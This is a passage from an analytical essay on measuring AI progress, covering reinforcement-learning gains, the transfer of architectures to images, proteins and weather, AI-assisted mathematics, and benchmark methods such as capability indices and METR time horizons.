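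Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every step still failed to learn combinations if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked combinations was enough to get them started. This is expected, because training has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group fails. Partial credit can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that reproduced a film quotation only about 0.5 per cent of the time failed to improve when the reward was all or nothing, but reached nearly 50 per cent when it also earned credit for getting close.

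Training's effect on the range of problems a model can solve follows the same pattern. When Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts, their mathematics-trained Qwen model usually solved fewer mathematics problems than its base model. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, the share solved rose from 34 to 51 per cent. In 12.7 per cent of its responses, the trained model also used a strategy that was absent from the base model's answers to the same question. That figure probably overstates the novelty, because they took only 16 base answers per question. A strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time.

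Reinforcement learning can add more to a base model on tasks with many steps. If a base model takes the right action 70 per cent of the time, it will complete a sequence of 20 actions without error in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, even though every action is well within its ability. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, although their individual actions were not generally better. On programming tasks, much of what the trained model had learned was how to recover from errors. It chose the better next action in only 46.8 per cent of situations, but in 67.3 per cent of those just after an error.

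Short training on single-answer problems therefore seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable, while training on combinations and long tasks can produce behaviour that the base model would almost never show. These experiments used much smaller models than the leading ones, and most used far less reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much the leading models have learned from it. The dispute matters less for measuring efficiency, because making a rare success reliable can save as much pretraining compute as teaching a new skill.

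### How far more training helps

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining loss falls as a power of compute, but they found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before training, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling on the score, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the rise. When B is close to 2, as in one set of the paper's experiments, training with three times C_mid gives 90 per cent of the possible gain, and training with ten times C_mid gives 99 per cent.

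A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier. Cheng and colleagues found that such curves predicted results well for mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were much less reliable for programming and planning.

Training recipes differ in the highest score they can reach as well as in how fast they improve, so a recipe that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised one recipe's ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. This improvement has no finite compute-equivalent gain at a score of 60 per cent, because no amount of compute would get the old recipe to that score.

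The ceiling also depends on the model. A large mixture-of-experts model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning, not counting the compute used to pretrain it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining affects reinforcement learning in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Models with more pretraining data improved faster under reinforcement learning, and the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. More pretraining had similar benefits in a language model trained on mathematics.

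Reasoning training thus seems to work poorly on small or lightly pretrained models, much as the transformer's advantage was smaller in small runs. ProRL is a partial exception, since its 1.5-billion-parameter model rivalled larger ones on some tests. But the later version that Yang examined started from a model already improved by distillation, so a small model may first need distillation from a larger one. Forethought points out that nobody has a formula relating training compute to the gain from reasoning training, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, where the benefit may matter most.

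### Why nobody can yet give a yearly rate

Ho and Berg's tenfold gain is between two kinds of model, so it isn't a yearly rate. Estimating a rate would require a series of models with known post-training compute, and developers rarely publish those compute figures. Outsiders often don't know which base model to compare with, either. For example, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so comparing R1 with V3 would miss some of the gain.

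Training compute is also no longer a good proxy for total compute, because a model can make up for less training by using more compute per answer. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per answer, while a reasoning model with the same score takes 10^24 FLOP to train and 10^15 FLOP per answer.

| Answers given | Ordinary model, total FLOP | Reasoning model, total FLOP | Gain from reasoning |
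|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10× |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5× |
| 10 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1× |
| 100 billion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.2× |

A study that counts only training compute would report a tenfold gain in every row.

A model's score depends on how long it is allowed to think. Yang selected problems on which reinforcement learning had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68 per cent and the starting models 44 per cent, but the starting models reached 80 per cent with 64,000 tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with agents, the advantage of training shrank when the agents could take only a few turns, and on some tasks it reversed. Different limits could therefore lead two studies of the same pair of models to different conclusions about whether training had helped.

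## What has come from carrying established architectures into new fields?

Fine-tuning and reasoning training start from a trained model. Researchers can also take only the architecture and train it from random weights on another kind of data, such as photographs or weather records. They have to convert the data into the lists of numbers that the architecture accepts, and replace next-token prediction with an output and a training goal that suit the field. They may also build in knowledge of the field, such as the geometry of molecules, so that the model needn't learn it from examples.

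The amount of new invention has varied widely.

| System | Input | Reused | Invented for the field | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (2020) | A photograph cut into patches | The standard transformer | Almost nothing beyond the patches | A category |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | A protein's sequence and those of its relatives | Attention; training methods from language and image models | Several new network parts and a new loss | The position of every atom except hydrogen |
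| Pangu-Weather (2022) | Blocks of the atmosphere | A transformer designed for images | Position terms for the Earth; a chain of four models | The weather some hours later |
| GraphCast (2022) | Weather at points on a global grid | Networks that simulate fluids | A mesh covering the globe at several scales | The weather six hours later |

### Treating an image as a sentence

A transformer compares every token with every other, which is far too expensive if each pixel is a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, or about 2.5 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches instead. An image of height H and width W, with patches P pixels wide, gives

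N = HW/P²

tokens. With 16-pixel patches that is 196 tokens and about 38,000 pairs. A matrix multiplication turns each patch into a vector, to which the model adds another vector for the patch's position. The rest of the network is a standard transformer.

Convolutional networks such as ResNet, the usual image models of the time, apply the same small filters across the image, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A transformer has to learn this. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. With 303 million, it overtook them, and the largest version reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

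The amount of compute saved depends on what the new model is compared with. One vision transformer slightly outscored a large ResNet trained on the same photographs, 87.76 to 87.54 per cent, using 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips instead of 9,900. That is about a 15-fold saving, but the training recipes also differed. In a more controlled comparison, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found a two- to fourfold saving.

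The apparent advantage of vision transformers over convolutional networks may come from comparison with a weak baseline. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, note that many papers compare vision transformers with the original ResNet. They instead trained NFNet, a convolutional network published at about the same time as the first vision transformers, and reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours of pretraining. They estimate that three strong vision transformers would need between 120,000 and 280,000 core-hours on the same chips to score between 90.2 and 90.45 per cent. The comparison slightly favours NFNet because its design suited those chips. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) also describes a redesigned convolutional network that matches or outperforms vision transformers of similar size.

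The transformer's advantage in classifying photographs is therefore probably small when both architectures are well designed and trained on plenty of data. Its practical advantage, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers can use similar components for images and text. As of 2026, the leading general-purpose models accept both.

### AlphaFold 2 and the parts that biology required

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, from 2018, borrowed its architecture from image recognition. It used a convolutional network to predict the distances between amino acids (*Before and after AlphaFold2*). It won that year's CASP, a blind contest held every two years, for which the organisers collect sequences whose structures laboratories are about to determine. CASP (2026) describes the same procedure for the latest round.

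DeepMind redesigned AlphaFold for the 2020 contest. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

AlphaFold 2 takes in the protein's sequence lined up with those of related proteins. Positions that tend to change together over evolution are often close together in the folded shape. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The entries in the second table have to be consistent, because real distances obey

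d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j)

for any three amino acids i, j and k. Jumper and colleagues therefore invented "triangle updates", which revise the entry for i and j using the entries that connect each of them to k. They also invented a form of attention that works with points in space, and a loss that compares the atoms' positions as seen from each amino acid in turn.

Jumper and colleagues borrowed much of AlphaFold 2's training method. As in BERT, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. They also adapted a technique from image recognition in which a trained model labels new examples for training its successor. Their first network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and they trained the final one on the confident predictions together with laboratory structures. The final training took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, or about 1,400 core-days, compared with 2,500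 for the largest vision transformer. This leaves out the compute used for the first network and any abandoned designs, but it suggests that compute wasn't the main reason for AlphaFold 2's lead.

Five years later, *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the specialised parts were necessary, using models of up to 3 billion parameters built from ordinary transformer blocks. On a measure of overall shape that runs from 0 to 1, the largest model scored 0.837 on a set of recent proteins, close to AlphaFold 2's 0.863. On harder proteins from the 2020 contest, it scored 0.720, compared with AlphaFold 2's 0.845.

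Even the smaller gap doesn't show that a general architecture could have predicted protein structures this well in 2020. Earlier models, including AlphaFold 2, predicted nearly all of the roughly 9 million structures that Wang and colleagues used to train SimpleFold. Some of the knowledge that Jumper and colleagues built into AlphaFold 2 may have reached SimpleFold through this data, much as a student model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher.

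The specialised parts were still in use in 2026, when *TurboPairFormer* described faster software for the triangle updates in OpenFold3, an open system. The problem is nearly solved for single, compact proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants in the 2024 round did not miss any overall shapes. Most methods in that round, especially the relatively successful ones, incorporated some version of AlphaFold, according to Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

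Work has moved on to proteins that bind to one another. In the 2026 contest, a team from Nankai University and a supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including one for protein complexes. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that the team's system runs several prediction engines and selects among their results. The research organisation Biohub (2026) reports leading results on complexes with ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. But the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* argues that AlphaFold 2 didn't lead to the further breakthroughs one might have expected.

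### Learning the weather from old records

Conventional forecasts solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. More compute makes them more accurate, but more historical data doesn't directly improve them. Neural forecasters instead learn from historical data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

*Pangu-Weather* (2022), from the Chinese company Huawei, adapts Swin, an image transformer, to weather forecasting by dividing the atmosphere into three-dimensional blocks. It was trained on 39 years of global data. An object in a photograph looks much the same wherever it appears, but the weather depends on latitude and height, so Pangu-Weather replaces Swin's relative position terms with ones specific to places on the Earth. It uses separate models that step forward 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. *KunPeng* (2025)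 gives the example of a forecast 107 hourly steps ahead, which takes eight predictions with these models combined instead of 107, leaving fewer chances for errors to build up.

Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) did better with a graph network instead of a transformer. Graph networks pass information between linked points and had already worked well in fluid simulations. GraphCast's network has only 36.7 million parameters and links 40,962 points around the globe, some to near neighbours and some over long distances. It predicts 227 quantities at each of about a million grid points, six hours ahead, and 40 steps give a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute.

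GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single physics forecast on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The usual error measure favours blurred forecasts, which avoid large mistakes by predicting something close to the average, so Lam and colleagues also compared the two after blurring each by the amount that suited it best. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0 per cent. It was also more accurate than Pangu-Weather on 99.2 per cent of the 252 targets they could compare. Two quite different architectures succeeded with the same 39 years of records, so the records probably mattered more than the choice between the two architectures.

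Those records depend on conventional forecasting, because ECMWF produces ERA5 with its physics model. The neural models also start each forecast from that model's estimate of current conditions. In early 2026, ECMWF tested an upgrade to the physics model. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that the physics forecasts improved, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's own AI system got worse. Developers had fine-tuned all three on output from earlier versions of the physics model. Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet, which had no such fine-tuning, were hardly affected.

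ECMWF fine-tuned its own system again and in May 2026 stopped running the four outside models, partly because it considered them out of date. Its system had entered regular service in February 2025, using about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics model, according to ECMWF (2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics model's for most variables. But the AI system tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, and its grid spacing is 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics model. ECMWF runs both systems and has extended the AI one to waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). The weather services of Germany, Canada and the United States now have AI models too.

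### Mathematics moved in the opposite direction

In mathematics, general models have overtaken systems built for the field. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and learned from the proofs that passed, using reinforcement learning.

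A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet, code or a proof checker, and that three former medallists graded its answers, which were written in ordinary prose. OpenAI said it developed the model for general reasoning rather than for the Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from an unexpected part of algebraic geometry.

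Progress in 2026 was much faster. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, and that OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

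General models seem to have taken over the work of the specialised provers, but not that of the proof checker. They can now find arguments and write them in Lean, a task AlphaProof was built specifically to do. AlphaProof was trained by rewarding whatever passed an automatic check. Reasoning training uses the same principle, though the laboratories haven't published enough to show how much one influenced the other. Lean and its library remain separate tools, built largely by mathematicians, and without them nobody could have checked a proof of this length in a day.

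Alpöge also contributed a specialist's judgement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his letter, in which he describes steering the work towards a simpler setting that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a general model can add to an expert's work, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without him.

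Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a limited test in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, where they asked general coding agents to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they had access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they didn't. They were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Mathematics has an advantage here because a program can reject a wrong proof, while confirming a protein's shape usually takes a laboratory.

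### How gains pass from one field to another

An application can benefit from later improvements to the method it uses. SimpleFold uses the SwiGLU activation, rotary position encoding and AdamW optimizer that Gundlach and colleagues tested on text, along with a normalisation technique from an image generator. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept their design simple partly so that they could use the efficient software already written for language models. Specialised parts cannot use some of these shared improvements, which is why OpenFold3's triangle updates needed their own software. Building in knowledge of the field helps most when data are scarce, but it can make later general improvements harder to adopt.

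Work on applications also contributes to general methods. Residual connections came from image recognition, and transformers now use them in every layer. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, cited by The Decoder, said the reinforcement learning system behind the Olympiad result also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest.

When fields share an architecture, their gains are hard to add up. Suppose a better architecture makes training three times as efficient, and each of ten fields adds a twofold improvement of its own. Every field could correctly report a sixfold gain, but combining the ten reports would count the architecture's threefold gain ten times.

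### Counting the fields that use deep learning

Economists have tried to measure how deep learning spreads into new fields. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) examines whether it is a "general method of invention", a technique for making discoveries that works in many fields. Double-cross hybridisation, a plant-breeding technique, is a method of invention but not a very general one, because it applies only to corn. The study treats every deep-learning publication outside computer science as an application. Within its technology category, it found 103,729 documents in computer science and 95,638 in engineering.

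*Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) uses papers on the preprint server arXiv to run three tests of whether deep learning is a general-purpose technology. The first test is rapid growth, and deep learning's share of the papers rose from 3 per cent before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards. Some of that rise may reflect changes in where researchers post their papers, since *Deep Learning in Science* notes that open platforms became especially popular with machine-learning researchers. *Deep learning, deep change?* notes that earlier researchers looked for general-purpose technologies in patent data, using citations and the growth of patent classes.

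These counts don't measure the size of a gain. A paper that applies a neural network to a problem without improving the results counts as much as AlphaFold 2. Measuring the gains directly is harder than measuring training efficiency, because the results are measured in ångströms, forecast errors and Olympiad points. Converting them into compute would require a scaling curve for the older method. Physics-based weather models improve with compute, so one could try to estimate how large a supercomputer they would need to match GraphCast. For proteins, the second-best method of 2020 might never have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy, however much compute it had.

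Failed transfers are also harder to find, since researchers have little reason to publish them. SimpleFold's comparison tables include one disappointing result. Other researchers had retrained AlphaFold 2 with a technique from image generation so that it would produce a range of plausible shapes. The retrained model was better at this, but its score on the harder proteins fell from 0.845 to 0.740. Blind contests reduce publication bias because the organisers score the losing entries as well. The 2020 protein contest had 146 entries, and most were far less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

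## How can overall capability be tracked when tests wear out?

Language models are easier to compare than systems built for separate fields, because many of them are scored on the same tests. But few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend over several years.

### Why tests wear out

A test is saturated once the best models get nearly everything right, which leaves a better model little room to score higher. Errors in the answer key make this happen sooner. A test can also be too hard to distinguish between weaker models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, while the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days.

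Scores can move through a test's useful range quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent between January and October 2025. When a test saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. A chart of many benchmarks therefore shows short, steep lines that nobody can join into a long trend, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

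Scores can also rise without any general improvement. Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers end up in the training data, so a model can recall answers instead of working them out. For example, a model that can solve half the questions on a test, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the whole test, will score 60 per cent instead of 50, because it gets all of that fifth right and half of the rest. Developers can also train toward a test without seeing its questions, by using many examples of the same kind, as in Millidge's account of Qwen3. This gives the model a real skill, but the skill may not extend far beyond that kind of question.

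These problems distort a trend in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. Saturation makes progress look too slow, because scores near the ceiling can't rise much. Contamination and training toward the test make it look too fast, because newer models have had more opportunity to learn from older tests.

### Putting many tests on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around saturation by combining tests of different difficulty. It assumes that

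score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b the benchmark's slope. As before, σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100 per cent over a narrow range of capability.

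Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so the researchers search for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. An invented example with two tests and three models shows how this works. Model C, the newest, has no score on the easy test.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 88% | 3 |

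The scale needs a zero and a unit, so let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The log-odds of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)), undo the S-curve, and the rest follows in four steps:

1. On the easy test, 73 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 1 and 88 per cent to log-odds of 2. Model A therefore has a capability of 1 and model B a capability of 2.
2. Model B scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is also 2.
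3. Model A is one unit below that difficulty and has log-odds of −2 on the hard test, so the hard test's slope is 2.
4. Model C has log-odds of 2 on the hard test. With a slope of 2, this puts C one unit above the difficulty, at 3.

The three models are equally spaced. On the easy test, C would have scored about 95 per cent, and the scores of 73, 88 and 95 would have made progress appear to be slowing.

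The result depends on model A's score on the hard test, since nobody could work out the slope without it. If the slope were 1 instead of 2, model C would be at 4, and the step from B to C would look twice as large as the step from A to B.

The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It used WinoGrande to set the zero and unit of its capability scale. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and leaving out random selections of benchmarks hardly changed this rate. Epoch AI applies the same method to new results in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a different zero and unit.

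A single number can't capture all of a model's strengths. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained about 81 per cent of the variation on average, though the researchers had used these same scores to make the fit.

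The researchers also looked for signs that developers had trained models for specific tests. They compared nine recent benchmarks for which a major developer had published a score with ten for which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference that large about 22 per cent of the time, so the gap could be chance. The check can't detect contamination that affects both groups equally, and a developer may train for a test without publishing the score.

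### From capability to algorithmic progress

To estimate algorithmic progress, the study assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C_m = k ln F + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To keep the two apart, the researchers estimated k from models of different sizes within one family, because these share a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data and gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

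e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Other reasonable choices give quite different answers.

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, models with record capability | 6× | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama families, models with the best methods for their date | 9× | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models together, models with record capability | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 2 to 400 |
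| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7 to 40 |

Most of the uncertainty in the first row comes from k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold gain per year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. With a smaller k, each unit of capability is worth more compute, so the same improvement in b produces a larger estimated gain. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

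The figure of 2.7 is probably too low, because fitting one line through all models attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute. The direct comparisons don't require a value for k, but each relies on a handful of models. Taken together, the results suggest a gain of several times a year, probably somewhat faster than the threefold rate from studies of text prediction, but they hardly narrow the range.

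### Has progress sped up?

The same series of capabilities can show whether progress has accelerated. The study fitted two straight lines joined at a break, estimated the date of the break from the data, and counted an acceleration if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first. The break came in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just below the threshold. This was five months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning training may not fully explain the faster progress, though the estimated date could easily be off by a few months.

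The test produces many false alarms. In simulations where progress doubled in speed, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no change, it reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The researchers recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

An acceleration can be hard to explain even when the measurement is sound. A November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Outsiders cannot easily decide between these explanations because, according to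 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit than the index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which mostly uses tasks from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity:

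1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. A model attempts each task six times, in a scaffold that gives it tools.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success P to the human time t: P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h.

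The constant β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is two hours and β is 0.9 (both invented values), the model succeeds on 65 per cent of one-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, is about 26 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them, since models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

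*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. In January 2026 it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and METR (2026) compares the results from the two sets.

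| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The recent trend became steeper with the new tasks because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The models hadn't changed, but METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

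### Where the tasks run out

Time horizons can saturate too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures to estimate an upper limit from. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon is four hours, still well within the reliable range.

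METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When models designed new ways to evaluate AI, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task within a year.

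Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the horizon probably overstates the progress between them.

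In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR largely accepts the first point. Its tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and involve no negotiation with colleagues. It also thinks an expert who already knows the project would be faster than its times suggest. These flaws weaken claims about what a model can do in an office more than they weaken comparisons between models on the same tasks.

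### Finished work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something closer to paid work. AI agents receive real freelance projects, and their score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

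This index doesn't require estimating how long a task takes, and a client could understand the result without knowing any statistics. However, like any percentage of this kind, it can't go above 100%. If scores keep rising at this pace, the index will saturate within a few years, and someone will have to find harder projects.

Developers have also begun to publish AI agents' success rates on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users.

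*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do. The essay puts the 80 per cent horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how tasks are timed, because a company's researchers know their own code and may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors would take. Adjusting for this would still leave a three- or fourfold difference, which the messiness of real projects could easily explain. Even so, OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so AI's performance on real work is improving quickly from a lower level.

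### Does capability have a unit?

A deeper objection to all these measures is that capability has no natural unit, so the shape of a trend may come from the scale researchers chose, as in Grace's chess example. In the invented example, models A, B and C were at 1, 2 and 3. Relabelling them 2, 4 and 8 and redrawing the curves to match would leave every predicted score unchanged. The models would stay in the same order, but steady progress would become exponential. The steps between models were equal only because the method assumes the same S-shaped curve for every test.

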